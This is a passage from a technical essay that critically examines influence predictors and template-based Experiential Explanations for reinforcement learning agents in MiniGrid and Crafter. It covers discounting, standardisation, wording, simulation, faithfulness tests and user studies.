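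But the reply supports only the general idea that nearby hazards shape what an agent learns, not the specific influence values. As the robot learns to walk past the stairs, p might fall from 0.5 to 0.001, but the average stairs influence on the short route would stay at 0.475. The influence value measures the opportunity for an accident, which the agent's growing skill doesn't reduce.

For some purposes, a person wants to know about the opportunity. Someone deciding where to put a gate, for example, can use the fact that the short route passes within one step of the stairs. But this version of the influence value cannot show whether the robot turned away because of the stairs.

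### Two predictors in MiniGrid

Alabdulkarim and colleagues built two quite different versions of the method. In their MiniGrid task, an agent crosses a room to a green square, past coloured shapes, some dangerous and others harmless. Reaching the green square gives a reward of 1 minus the fraction of the allowed steps the agent has used, so arriving sooner gives a higher reward. Stepping into a dangerous object gives −1. Either event ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. This version uses two influence predictors, one for the goal and one for all the dangerous objects together. Both are deep Q-networks that use the update rule with the max.

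The agent's discount factor is 0.99 and the predictors' is 0.5, a choice for which the paper gives no reason. The gap between them is larger than it may look. The next table shows the highest influence value of a source of size 1 at various distances, together with the figures for 0.95, the discount factor in the second version:

| Moves needed to reach the source | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
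|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.815 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.630 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.377 | 0.826 |

The MiniGrid predictors give much less weight to distant goals than the agent does. A goal ten moves away keeps over 90% of its weight in the agent's own calculation, but its influence value is almost zero. The predictors can still rank routes that differ close by. With γ at 0.5, the stairs influence at the fork would average 0.375 on the short route and 0.083 on the long one, the same order as before. They are of little use for explaining a choice that depends on something across the room.

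The mismatch also means that adding the two influences doesn't give the agent's own value. Laroche and colleagues note that when a reward is split into parts, the expected totals of the parts add up to the expected total of the whole only if all the parts share a discount factor.

A low discount factor does help limit the overestimation that tends to result from taking a max over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions have the same true value and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and on average it overshoots by 0.05. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* explains that this bias builds up because each update uses estimates that earlier updates have already inflated. If every state had such a pair of actions, the error would settle at 0.05 with γ at 0.5 and at nearly 5 with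 γ at 0.99, in a task where no true value exceeds 1.

Another weakness is that the danger predictor has fewer collisions to learn from as the agent improves. Each predictor's buffer holds 50,000 transitions, roughly 4% of the agent's total of about 1.2 million training steps. A standard buffer discards its oldest entries to make room for new ones. As the agent gets better at avoiding dangerous objects, early collisions drop out of the buffer and few new ones replace them.

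### Fifteen predictors in Crafter

The second version runs in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Alabdulkarim and colleagues gave their agent the persona of a digger in search of a diamond. Finding the diamond earns a reward of 50, and every other achievement has a reward between −1 and +1. The agent is penalized for straying from its persona by making weapons or killing. The map is the same in every episode, but the starting point varies.

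| Reward | What the influence predictors track |
|---|---|
| Positive (10 predictors) | Collecting wood, stone, coal, iron and diamond; making a wood, stone and iron pickaxe; placing a table and a furnace |
| Negative (4 predictors) | Making a wood, stone and iron sword; defeating a zombie |
| Either (1 predictor) | Gains and losses of health |

Here the predictors and the agent all train with PPO and use a γ of 0.95. PPO learns from rollouts, which are stretches of recent play. Each predictor uses the agent's rollouts, including its observations, actions and the probabilities of those actions, but only the rewards from the predictor's own source. Each predictor also has its own critic for that source.

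This brings the influence values much closer to a true decomposition. A critic trained in this way learns from what followed the agent's actual actions, so its estimate contains no max over actions the agent didn't take. If the fork robot's stairs predictor worked like this, and the robot had settled on the long route, the stairs influence at the fork would be close to 0. In Laroche and colleagues' terms, the Crafter predictors are nearly empathic, while the MiniGrid ones are egocentric. Alabdulkarim and colleagues present the two versions as applications of the same method and don't discuss this difference, but it changes how to read an influence value of 0.5. In MiniGrid the value reflects reward the agent could get from a source, while in Crafter it reflects reward the agent is expected to get.

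Because a critic values only states, comparing two actions in Crafter means simulating both and looking at the states they lead to.

The health predictor is an exception to the use of absolute values and keeps the sign of its reward. If an agent loses 1 point of health reward and then regains it, the net change is 0, but the absolute values would sum to 2. Alabdulkarim and colleagues could have split health into separate sources for gains and losses, but they preferred not to alter the game's own signal.

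They argue that standardising the values afterwards corrects any inconsistency. Standardising usually means subtracting a predictor's average from each of its values and dividing by their typical spread, which puts all fifteen predictors on one scale. Without a step like this, the diamond's reward of 50 would outweigh everything else. But standardising cannot change the direction in which a predictor's value moves. When the agent is heading into danger, the zombie predictor's value rises and the health predictor's value falls, so someone looking for the largest influence may find the zombie and miss the threat to the agent's health.

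Standardising also has a drawback for the other predictors, because a high value now means that a source matters more than it usually does, which may still be very little. The diamond and the wooden pickaxe can have equal standardised influence even when the agent expects fifty times as much reward from the diamond.

### Spikes before each achievement

Alabdulkarim and colleagues plotted the standardised influence values over a whole Crafter episode and found a series of spikes. An achievement's influence rises as the agent approaches it and drops immediately after the agent attains it.

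Discounting accounts for the climb, and the drop comes because the predictor counts only reward that is still to come.

The spikes, read from left to right, show the order in which the agent pursues its subgoals. Alabdulkarim and colleagues call this a useful emergent property of the technique, one that doesn't appear in MiniGrid, where the first reward of any kind ends the episode. The order alone adds little, because a plain log of the rewards would contain it and the game dictates much of it, since an agent cannot mine stone before it has a pickaxe. The climb before each spike is more informative because it appears before the agent reaches the subgoal. A user who stops the game during the climb can see, for example, that the agent is after wood before it has touched a tree.

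### Leaving the agent alone

The main advantage that Alabdulkarim and colleagues claim over reward decomposition is that the agent's network, learning rule and rewards do not change. This avoids the risk of the performance loss that MacGlashan and colleagues saw at first. In principle, influence predictors can work with any agent whose transitions the designer can observe during training, including one that has no Q-values to decompose.

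Like reward decomposition, influence predictors need a reward that comes from separate, named sources. They are also hard to add to an agent that someone else has already trained, because a robot that has learned to avoid the stairs, for example, provides no falls to learn from. Each source needs its own network, so Crafter required training fifteen networks in addition to the agent's own.

The larger drawback is that the predictors are approximations separate from the Q-values the agent acts on. By contrast, if the stairs component of a decomposed Q-value is wrong, the agent acts on that error, and the explanation shows the same number the agent used.

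An agent has no such link to its influence predictors. In MiniGrid, they have different networks, discount factors and learning rules, and share only a history. The stairs predictor can be badly wrong about a corridor that the agent handles well, or right about one where the agent has learned a pointless detour. The robot's behaviour would not reveal either error.

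## How do influence values become an answer in words?

To get an Experiential Explanation, a user names the action she expected the agent to take. A program then simulates two paths, scores both with the influence predictors, and uses a template to describe the difference in a sentence or two, without showing her the influence values.

### One question from start to finish

The robot at the fork, with the slippery square beside the stairs, has set off on the long route, and the user asks why it did not take the short one. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' procedure, a simulator first runs the agent's policy from the fork until the episode ends and records the path. It then returns to the fork, forces the action the user named, resumes the policy and records a second path.

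The predictors score every state on both paths. For an aggregated explanation, the program averages the scores:

average influence of source c = (1/n) × the sum of max U_c(s, a) over all n states s on the path

The program assigns each source to the path where its average is higher, and leaves out any source whose averages are about the same on both. With the figures already worked out for the fork, and a simulated robot that happens not to slip, the result is:

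| Source | Short route (the user's) | Long route (the agent's) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.475 | 0.15 | Assigned to the short route |
| Goal | 0.785 | 0.781 | Left out |

Only the stairs remain, so the answer is about the stairs. Alabdulkarim and colleagues give this sentence for their original stairs robot: "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." If the goal averages had differed too, the program would have added a sentence about the goal.

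The agent and its predictors contain no text describing stairs or falling, so the designer supplies it through what Alabdulkarim and colleagues call an enhanced reward function. Besides the usual number, this function returns text describing the circumstances of the reward. A fall, for example, returns −1 and "fall down stairs", and the template inserts that text into the explanation. The designer's description must also indicate whether the source is a threat or an attraction, because the stairs predictor is trained on absolute values and its output has no minus sign.

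The MiniGrid agent has one sentence template for each of its two predictors. If the user's path has more danger influence than the agent's, the sentence includes the danger and ends with the statement that the agent's direction is safer. If the user's path has less goal influence, the sentence includes the goal and the statement that the agent's direction is better. In the 2023 version of the paper, Alabdulkarim and colleagues showed the sentence above a map with both paths.

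That version also had two fallbacks, making four forms of explanation in a fixed order: danger influence, goal influence, the cost of each path, and the final reward. The fallbacks don't need an influence predictor, because the simulation already provides both figures. They give plain answers, which are sometimes the best ones. If the floor is dry and a user asks why the robot did not take the long route, the real reason is that the long route takes two extra moves. The goal template would express this less directly, by describing the route as passing through regions "less influenced" by the goal.

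### Choosing among fifteen sources

An average over a whole Crafter episode would take in hundreds of moves and many finished tasks. The local explanation therefore covers only the disputed action and the five steps after it. An "action" here can be a whole errand, such as fetching wood from a particular forest. The program finds the strongest source in each state and collects the results:

leading sources of a segment = the set of sources c that have the highest U_c(s) in at least one state s of the segment

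It does this for both the agent's segment and the user's. If the two sets are the same, it averages each source's influence over each segment and takes the three sources with the highest averages.

One generated explanation begins "Jade needed wood and chose to get it from the sparse forest." Jade is the agent, and wood was the strongest source of reward when she made the decision. The explanation then lists what Jade prioritised next (a table, a stone pickaxe and stones) and what she would have had to think about in the dense forest (a wooden pickaxe, her health and zombies). Alabdulkarim and colleagues made small edits by hand before participants read the sentences, changing a tense or adding an article.

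The set rule can leave out a source that always ranks second. Suppose, with made-up values, that wood scores 2.0, 0.2 and 2.0 over three states, zombies score 0.1, 2.1 and 0.1, and the table scores 1.9 throughout. The set contains wood and zombies but not the table, even though the table has the highest average, 1.9.

The three-source rule has a different problem. If the user's action is very similar to the agent's, both lists can be the same, and the program still produces an explanation stating that the other action would have meant thinking about those same things "instead".

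Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested finished explanations on people, but did not vary these rules one at a time. The weaknesses described here come from applying the rules to small invented cases, which show that a sentence can mislead but not how often it does.

### When the robot turns back

If the robot turns back after its forced step, the program compares the agent's path with a two-move detour instead of the short route the user meant.

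Suppose the robot can move in both directions, and at the junction it is four moves from a fall. The short route has six squares, counting the junction, and its fourth square is right beside the stairs. The long route has eight squares and leads steadily away from them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average stairs influence is:

| Path | Average stairs influence |
|---|---|
| The agent's own long route | 0.519 |
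| One forced step up, then back and round | 0.569 |
| The short route the user had in mind | 0.858 |

The difference relevant to the user's question is 0.339, but the program computes 0.050. It might well treat that as no difference and leave out the stairs, which are the whole reason for the robot's choice. With the 2023 fallbacks, it could then report that going up takes more moves, which is true of the detour but not of the route she asked about. A map showing both paths would at least let her see what went wrong.

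A user can avoid this problem by prescribing the whole path, if she knows to. It matters less in Crafter, where the forced action already covers the whole trip to the forest.

Other researchers have tried to make the simulation itself more persistent. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, build a "foil policy" from the user's question. They add a second set of values to the agent's own:

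Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the agent's learned Q-value, and Q_I is a bonus for doing what the user asked, meant to outweigh the agent's own preference near the starting state and fade with distance. The bonus is weighted by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the start and σ is a setting. With σ at 2, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of 2 and 0.02 at a distance of 4. The simulated agent tries to follow the request for a few steps, then gradually returns to its own policy.

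van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the actions outright because the agent can still deviate where that pays off, so the path remains one it might plausibly take. The price is an extra round of learning in simulation for each question.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) offers a simpler remedy. Its Deviate and Continue method rules out any deviating action that would bring the new path back onto the original one. The paper tries one, two or three such deviations. After that, the policy chooses actions without this restriction, so a robot whose policy favors turning back could still do so later.

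Some users will not have a particular action in mind. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to answer questions about an agent, separates "why not b at this moment?" from requests for more cautious behaviour or a different control rule. Someone who asks why the robot did not go up might want to know why it isn't bolder, and comparing two paths from one corner would not tell her that.

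### A short danger on a long path

Averaging over a path hides brief dangers. At the original fork, where all moves are one-way, the short route's 0.475 is a total of 1.9 averaged over four squares. If the user proposed a third route that also passed the stairs on its second square but took 20 squares to reach the goal, the same total would average 0.095, lower than the 0.15 for the robot's own safe route.

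This measure assigns the stairs to the safe route, so the danger template would not apply to the user's path and her answer would not mention the stairs. Leaving out the fork, which all the routes share, would restore the right order (0.053 against 0). The danger would still look small, however, and each square added to the end of the route would make it look smaller.

Summing the values without dividing by the path's length has the opposite fault, because many small values add up over a long walk at a safe distance. For dangers, I expect the peak value on each path, excluding the shared start, to work better than either the sum or the average.

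The peak is the same whether a route has one dangerous square or ten, but at the fork it is 1 for any route past the stairs and 0 for the safe route.

### The diamond and the other fourteen

The aggregated rule only compares the same source's average influence on two paths. Standardising the values would shift and stretch both averages in the same way, so it would not change which is higher. The local rule compares different sources with one another, so its result depends on how their values are scaled.

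Without standardising, a diamond the agent is sure to reach, even 77 moves away, would outweigh an achievement worth 1 on the next move. Standardising stops the diamond from dominating, but it can overcorrect. Suppose the zombie predictor averages 0.02 with a typical spread of 0.01, and the diamond predictor averages 20 with a spread of 10. A zombie value of 0.06 then standardises to 4, and a diamond value of 45 to only 2.5. The explanation would mention zombies, although the diamond is worth 750 times as much to the agent at that moment.

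An explanation could instead subtract one path's values from the other's before comparing sources, as Juozapaitis and colleagues do with decomposed Q-values. If the agent expects 30 from the diamond whichever forest it visits, the diamond cancels out. If the dense forest delays the diamond by one move, the difference is 1.5, more than any other single achievement can contribute. The delay would then be the main reason for the choice, though users might tire of hearing about it.

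### "Fear", "safer" and "dangerous zombies"

The stairs average measures how close a path comes to a fall. The path with the lower average can fairly be called "safer" if the user takes that to mean "further from the stairs". But most people would take it to mean "less likely to end in a fall", and on a dry floor, a robot that never slips is equally unlikely to fall on either route. "Fear" is harder to justify because it attributes an emotion to the robot and presents the stairs as its motive, which the averages cannot establish.

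In the Crafter example, the zombie predictor tracks the penalty for *defeating* a zombie, so a high value means that the agent is close to killing one. The health predictor tracks any harm a zombie does to the agent. Yet the explanation is that the dense forest involves "avoiding dangerous zombies", which Alabdulkarim and colleagues take to mean that the forest is dangerous because zombies roam there.

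The health wording is doubtful too. The health predictor keeps the sign of its reward, so its value is high when the agent expects to gain health. If the program picks the highest values, as the selection rule requires, "fearing for its health" would appear when the agent expects its health to improve.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that templates are rigid and formulaic, and cite preliminary work by Tambwekar and Gombolay suggesting that variations in surface wording may matter little. That may be true of style, but replacing "defeating a zombie" with "avoiding dangerous zombies" changes the claim, and a more fluent language generator could make the same mistake harder to spot. A more literal sentence for the stairs robot would be "The upper route passes right beside the stairs, and a fall there costs a point."

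### A simulator that can run both paths

These explanations require a way to predict where both paths lead, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues assume a simulator or a world model (a learned model of how the environment responds to actions) that is accurate enough to predict the outcomes of actions. Unlike grid worlds and games, a robot in a house does not come with one.

Chance complicates the comparison even with a perfect simulator. On the slippery floor, one in five simulated runs of the short route ends on the stairs after two squares. In such a run, the average stairs influence is 0.95 instead of 0.475, and the average goal influence is 0.619 instead of 0.785. The goal influence then also differs between the routes, so one unlucky run would add a sentence to the user's explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step, or building a model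 of all the possible paths and their probabilities. The agent never slips on the most probable path, so an explanation based on that path would leave out the event that makes the short route a bad choice.

In Crafter, the zombies also move around. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two simulated futures can each look plausible but make a bad comparison if hidden background factors differ between them. If a zombie wanders into the path in one run but not the other, the explanation will wrongly attribute a chance difference to the agent's choice. *Look Back* (2026) trains world models to predict what another action would have led to under the same random events. It finds such models easier to learn than ordinary ones when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the environment. The method is meant to train better agents, but an explanation needs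 the same kind of comparison.

A learned model is likely to be least accurate on the path the user asks about, because the agent has probably seldom taken it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) use an agent's own world model to explain its behaviour. They note that the model has to predict well in parts of the environment that the agent seldom visits, and that world models tend to forget how the environment behaves where this doesn't directly affect the policy. For example, a robot that has long avoided the stairs may have a poor model of the corridor beside them.

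## Do the influence values match what drives the agent?

An Experiential Explanation is faithful only if the rewards named in it are the ones that led to the agent's choice. The predictors are separate networks, so their design doesn't guarantee this. Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore checked whether the influence values, taken together, point to the action the agent takes and, in Crafter, whether they also add up to the agent's own estimate of its future reward.

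### Predicting the next action

They turned influence values into a choice of action in two ways. A subtraction rule adds up the positive predictors' values for each action, subtracts the negative predictors' values and picks the winner:

predicted action = the action a with the highest (sum of positive U_c(s, a) − sum of negative U_c(s, a))

They also trained a classifier, a support vector machine, to predict from the influence values which action the agent tends to take.

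| Environment | Method | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Subtraction rule, all states | 72% |
| MiniGrid | Subtraction rule, influence above 0.1 | 83% |
| MiniGrid | Subtraction rule, higher thresholds | Above 90% |
| MiniGrid | Classifier | 76% |
| Crafter | Subtraction rule | 73.35% |
| Crafter | Classifier, four movement actions | 69.61% |
| Crafter | Classifier, all eleven actions | 60.71% |

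The subtraction rule tests the influence values, because a predictor that exaggerates a danger can make the rule predict the wrong choice. At the fork on the dry floor, with γ = 0.9, the goal influence is 0.729 for the short route and 0.590 for the long one. The stairs influence of setting out on the short route is 0.9, because the imagined agent that tries to fall could do so on its second move. The rule therefore scores the short route at 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171 and predicts the long one, but a robot that never slips takes the short one. Such errors may account for some of the 28% disagreement in MiniGrid.

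The classifier is a more lenient test because it learns what each value means, so it would score just as well if the goal and stairs values were swapped. Its 76% score is evidence that the influence values carry information about the agent's next action, but not that a template is correct in presenting a high stairs value as a reason to stay away.

For Crafter, Alabdulkarim and colleagues compare the classifier with random guessing, which would be right about 9% of the time with eleven actions (and 25% with four). Random guessing is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a map repeats itself. If one move made up 40% of its steps, a program that always guessed that move would score 40% without using any influence values. They note that training sampled some trajectories far more than others, which made the classifier hard to train, and that other classifiers may do better. The classifier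 beat the subtraction rule in MiniGrid but did worse than it in Crafter, which supports their view.

The 73.35% is harder to interpret. The subtraction rule needs a number for every action, but the critics of the Crafter predictors give one number per state, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues do not say what they used instead.

### High agreement close to a reward

Alabdulkarim and colleagues expected the predictors to do better near a reward, where they thought its influence on the agent would be stronger. They filtered the MiniGrid states by influence, raising the threshold from 0.1 in steps of 0.1. An earlier version of their paper specifies that at least one predictor had to exceed the threshold. The states above 0.1 covered at least 20% of the environment. Above 0.2, the goal predictor alone matched the agent every time. They conclude that faithfulness is very high when decisions are most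 important.

Their discount factor suggests a narrower reading, though they do not report it themselves. With γ at 0.5, a source of size 1 has an influence of 0.125 at four moves and 0.063 at five. An influence above 0.1 therefore means that a reward or a danger lies within about four moves, and above 0.2 within about three. The goal has to be a little closer, because its reward is always less than 1. So the perfect score comes from states where the agent is very close to the green square, and any rule that heads for a nearby green square would probably score as well.

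These may also be important decisions, since a wrong step next to a dangerous object ends the episode. But people ask for explanations at forks, where the reward that explains the agent's detour may be ten moves away and still strongly affect its choice. If the tested states were spread evenly over the room, the overall agreement of 72% implies that agreement in the weak-influence states was at most about 69%.

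Alabdulkarim and colleagues attribute the weaker results to sampling, because the agent chooses where to go and the predictors get little training data from places it rarely visits. The discount factor is probably another cause. If one action leaves the goal ten moves away and another leaves it twelve moves away, their influence values are about 0.0020 and 0.0005, and a small network error could easily reverse their order.

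### Fifteen values and one total

In Crafter, Alabdulkarim and colleagues also compared the predictors with the agent's critic. For every state on a test run, they added the values of the positive predictors and the health predictor, subtracted those of the negative predictors, and measured how far the result was from the critic's value as a percentage. Over nine runs with the same agent and map but different starting points, the root-mean-square error averaged 3.13% and ranged from 2.45% to 3.82%.

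The result is good evidence that the predictors learned properly as a group, but much weaker evidence that each one did. Expected reward is the sum of the expected rewards from each source. The Crafter predictors learn from the agent's own behaviour, use its discount factor and between them receive its rewards, so their values should add up to the critic's value. A small total error confirms that they roughly do. But errors in individual predictors can cancel, a problem that Alabdulkarim and colleagues do not discuss. If the coal predictor gives 0.9 where the true figure is 0.4, and the iron predictor gives 0.1 where the true figure is 0.6, the total is exactly right.

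The diamond gives a reward of 50 and any other achievement gives at most 1, so large errors in the other predictors are easy to miss even when errors don't cancel out. When the agent is nine moves from a diamond it is sure to reach, the diamond contributes about 33 to the total value. The usual error of 3.13% of 33 is slightly more than 1, so the zombie predictor could output zero everywhere without pushing the total outside that error.

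The margin is tighter earlier in an episode. In an example from the user study, the agent's value is 6.99 after it fetches wood from the sparse forest and 5.59 after it goes to the dense one. An error of 3.13% is about 0.2, much less than the gap of 1.4, so the summed predictors would probably identify the forest the agent prefers. But the explanation is about why the agent prefers that forest, so the individual values must be right too.

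Two further gaps separate this test from the explanations. First, the critic does not choose the agent's actions. Second, the nine runs followed the agent's own routes, where the predictors have the most data, but half of every explanation concerns a route the agent did not take.

A researcher could check each predictor directly using only the simulator, by letting the agent play on from the same state a few hundred times, recording the discounted reward from each source, and comparing the averages with the fifteen outputs. Juozapaitis and colleagues made this kind of comparison with exact values in Cliffworld. *xSRL* (2024), a method for explaining agents that weigh a task against safety, reports separate errors for the task value and the risk value. Among the agents with an added safety mechanism, the lowest error for risk was 33.2%. The paper normalises its errors differently, so this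 figure is not comparable with 3.13%, but it shows that one part of the value can be quite inaccurate in a way that a combined score might hide.

### Swapping wood and stone

One way to judge a faithfulness metric is to give it an explanation known to be wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for language models by measuring how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

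If someone swapped the labels on the wood and stone predictors in Crafter, the explanation that Jade "needed wood" would falsely cite stone instead, but all three scores would stay the same. The subtraction rule would pick the same actions because both predictors are positive. The classifier would learn equally well because it would have the same inputs in a different order, and the total would not change.

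Nobody is likely to make that mistake, because the labels come from the reward function, but the scores also wouldn't reveal any other error that moves value from one positive source to another. MiniGrid is safer in this respect because it has one positive and one negative predictor, and swapping them would make the subtraction rule favour the dangerous objects.

No single score is enough to determine how faithful an explanation is. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that criteria differ in which comparisons they draw, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results, and that they can rank the same explanations differently. Agreement on actions and agreement on total value are both reasonable criteria, but neither measures reward sources separately, and an Experiential Explanation makes a claim about those sources.

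### Explaining one model with another

These details reflect a more general objection to explaining one model with another. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) frames the objection in terms of what could prove an explanation wrong. Anyone can test the claim "with the iron removed, the agent would do something else" by removing the iron and running the agent. The paper calls a tool that reports such results inherently faithful. It calls substitute models, saliency maps and feature-importance scores only potentially faithful, because running the agent does not directly settle whether their output is true. It cites earlier experiments in which some explanation methods gave similar outputs even after researchers had changed the parameters of the model being explained.

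A version of this criticism applies to influence predictors. A predictor is a fixed network once training ends, so if someone then altered the agent's network to ignore stairs, the stairs influence of every square would stay the same. The explanation could change only if the simulated paths changed.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues accept that their predictors are "outside of the black box". They argue that the predictors train alongside the agent on the same transitions, so if the predictors have learned correctly, they should be able to estimate the agent's actions with high accuracy. The researchers do not expect the predictors to replicate those actions, because the predictors learn influences and do not generate behaviour.

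The influence predictors learn from the same experience as the agent, which is an advantage over a model fitted afterwards, since that model would see few falls or none. But the predictors and the agent can draw different conclusions from the same experience, and in MiniGrid their discount factors and learning rules differ enough to make this likely. Whether the predictors "have learned correctly" is also most of what is in dispute.

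The second half of the reply also weakens the action-matching tests. *ReShap* (2026) uses the same kind of score, the percentage of states in which two policies choose the same action, to compare a complex policy with a simpler one that stands in for it. The score suits a stand-in, which is meant to act like the original, but matching actions is not enough for a model that is meant to give reasons. Kim and colleagues show two agents that take the same action in the same state but have learned different rules for choosing it.

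Kim and colleagues do not claim that running the agent is always the better method. Running the agent answers narrow questions about one altered state, and a successful alteration does not prove that it found the only cause. They therefore use richer methods to suggest explanations and then run the agent to test them. Influence predictors could work well for suggesting explanations. Part of an Experiential Explanation already meets Kim and colleagues' stricter standard, since both paths come from running the real policy. The simulation shows that the robot passes the stairs if forced up, but the claim that it went down because of the stairs still needs a test.

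### Moving the danger

A researcher can test an explanation by changing the source of reward and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. MiniGrid suits this test because its rooms contain both dangerous and harmless shapes. If the explanation is that the agent went up to avoid the blue obstacles, the researcher can swap them with harmless purple ones on the other route. The agent should now go down. Moving a harmless shape by the same distance, with nothing else changed, should not affect the agent's route. Swapping shapes is also a better test than deleting them, since a room with no obstacles may be unlike any the agent saw in training.

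Gyevnar and Towers describe a test of this kind for human participants. In their example, an agent controls a soldier who protects a villager from skeletons, and participants pick the change that would alter the soldier's action, such as removing the nearest skeleton or moving the villager three squares closer. The correct answers come from running the agent, so the same changes could be used to test an explanation without human participants.

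Kim and colleagues automated the whole procedure in Crafter. They trained three agents with different rewards: a Diamond Seeker, an Item Hoarder that is rewarded for a large inventory, and a Pacifist that loses reward for attacking monsters. For each of 41 situations, a language model derives five predictions from an explanation. Each prediction specifies a change to the state and the action the agent should then take. A program makes each change and runs the agent. The score is the fraction of predictions that come true.

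The strongest existing approach, a dashboard of outputs from several explanation tools, scored 0.20. A system in which a language model turned such outputs into prose scored 0.17, although its text scored 0.90 for informativeness and 0.99 for fluency in the same evaluation. Kim and colleagues' own system, which tests its claims by running the agent before it writes the final answer, scored 0.46. Asking the language model only to reflect on its draft left the score at 0.18. These scores depend on which predictions the language model chose to derive, and an explanation that makes only simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues did not include influence predictors, but the low scores of fluent explanations are a reason to test "avoiding dangerous zombies" in the same way. A researcher could remove the zombies from the dense forest and see whether Jade goes there.

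If she still chose the sparse forest, that would count against the explanation without disproving it, because another reason might be enough on its own to produce the same choice. At the slippery fork, fencing off the stairs changes the robot's route, but cancelling the penalty does not. An explanation therefore has to specify which change would affect the choice.

The test should measure whether the agent changes its route, rather than how far its performance drops. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and count a larger drop in performance as higher fidelity. That makes sense for a feature the agent relies on to succeed. But removing a hazard such as stairs would leave performance the same or improve it, so an explanation that accurately marked the stairs as critical would score badly.

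### Agents with known rewards

Changing a trained agent's environment shows what it responds to now. A researcher can find out which rewards shaped the agent by training several agents that are identical except for one reward.

Influence predictors have to be checked against the agents' behaviour. The predictors learn directly from the rewards, so doubling the stairs penalty doubles the stairs influence even if the agent behaves exactly as before. A check that the influence values rise with the penalty would therefore pass automatically.

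The fork shows what a better comparison could reveal. If the slip probability is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and we train one robot for each penalty size, the long route is worth 0.590 at every penalty size, both to the robot and under the subtraction rule with MiniGrid-style predictors.

| Stairs penalty | Short route, true value | Robot takes | Short route, subtraction rule | Rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
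| 0.05 | 0.652 | Short | 0.611 | Short |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | Short | 0.206 | Long |
| 1 | 0.566 | Long | −0.244 | Long |

The robot changes route when the penalty passes 0.73, but the rule's prediction changes at 0.073. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten because the predictor treats a fall as certain, while the robot actually falls one time in ten. A researcher who tested only a penalty of 1, which is above both thresholds, would find that the prediction matched the robot's choice.

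The four Ms. Pacman agents in Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, would be another hard case. Each agent learned from a different reward, and participants had to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. The agent called Survive receives +0.5 for each step it stays alive, and the one called Lose a Life receives −0.5. In a forecast of future rewards, the minus sign alone could identify Lose a Life. Influence predictors drop the sign, so both agents' predictors would train on a reward of 0.5 per step. Under the rule with the max, both would estimate the value of staying alive as long as possible, and only the designer's label would distinguish the two agents.

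Even when the reward is known, training can produce an agent with a different goal. The trained agents' choices are therefore the final check. Each setting needs several agents, so that accidents of training are not mistaken for effects of the reward.

A planned benchmark would add faults other than a changed reward. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a language model a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, then measuring how well the agent performs after the model tries to repair it. The baseline is a language model with no explanation method. One fault cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. Another lowers the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so that it settles for small treasures nearby. The methods to be tested include reward decomposition but not influence predictors.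 Influence predictors could well help with the first fault, because the large treasure's influence would be suspiciously low. They would help less with the second, because the MiniGrid predictors use their own discount factor, which would be the same for a short-sighted agent as for a far-sighted one.

Rachum and colleagues have no results yet, but they predict that some methods will be worse than no explanation because they will confidently report something true that didn't cause the fault. For example, if a steering bug makes a robot take the long way round on a dry floor, a method might correctly report that the short route passes right beside the stairs.

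## Do people predict the agent better after reading these explanations?

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful by running the agent, but they need human participants to find out whether it helps people. They can ask participants what they think of an explanation, or set them a task and measure how well they do. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did both, in one study with MiniGrid and another with Crafter. In both studies, the participants who read Experiential Explanations predicted the agent's choices best. How much the influence predictors contributed is less clear, because the explanations also named dangers and priorities that the other groups had to work out for themselves.

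### Asking people and testing them

Both studies follow a framework that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and later published in a journal as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Hoffman and colleagues suppose that good, satisfying explanations give users a good mental model (an understanding) of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Each link is a hypothesis, so they want researchers to measure satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance separately.

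Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. Users rate statements such as "This explanation of how the tool works is satisfying" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In a trial with eight volunteers, good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of significance. The bad ones contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so the trial suggests that the scale can detect a very poor explanation. The scale cannot show that a satisfied user actually understands the system, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

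In a prediction task, participants look at a test case and say what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues recommend such tasks as a quick way to learn about a user's mental model, if researchers also collect a confidence rating and a written reason for each prediction. They also recommend using more than one kind of test. In an older experiment they cite, people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

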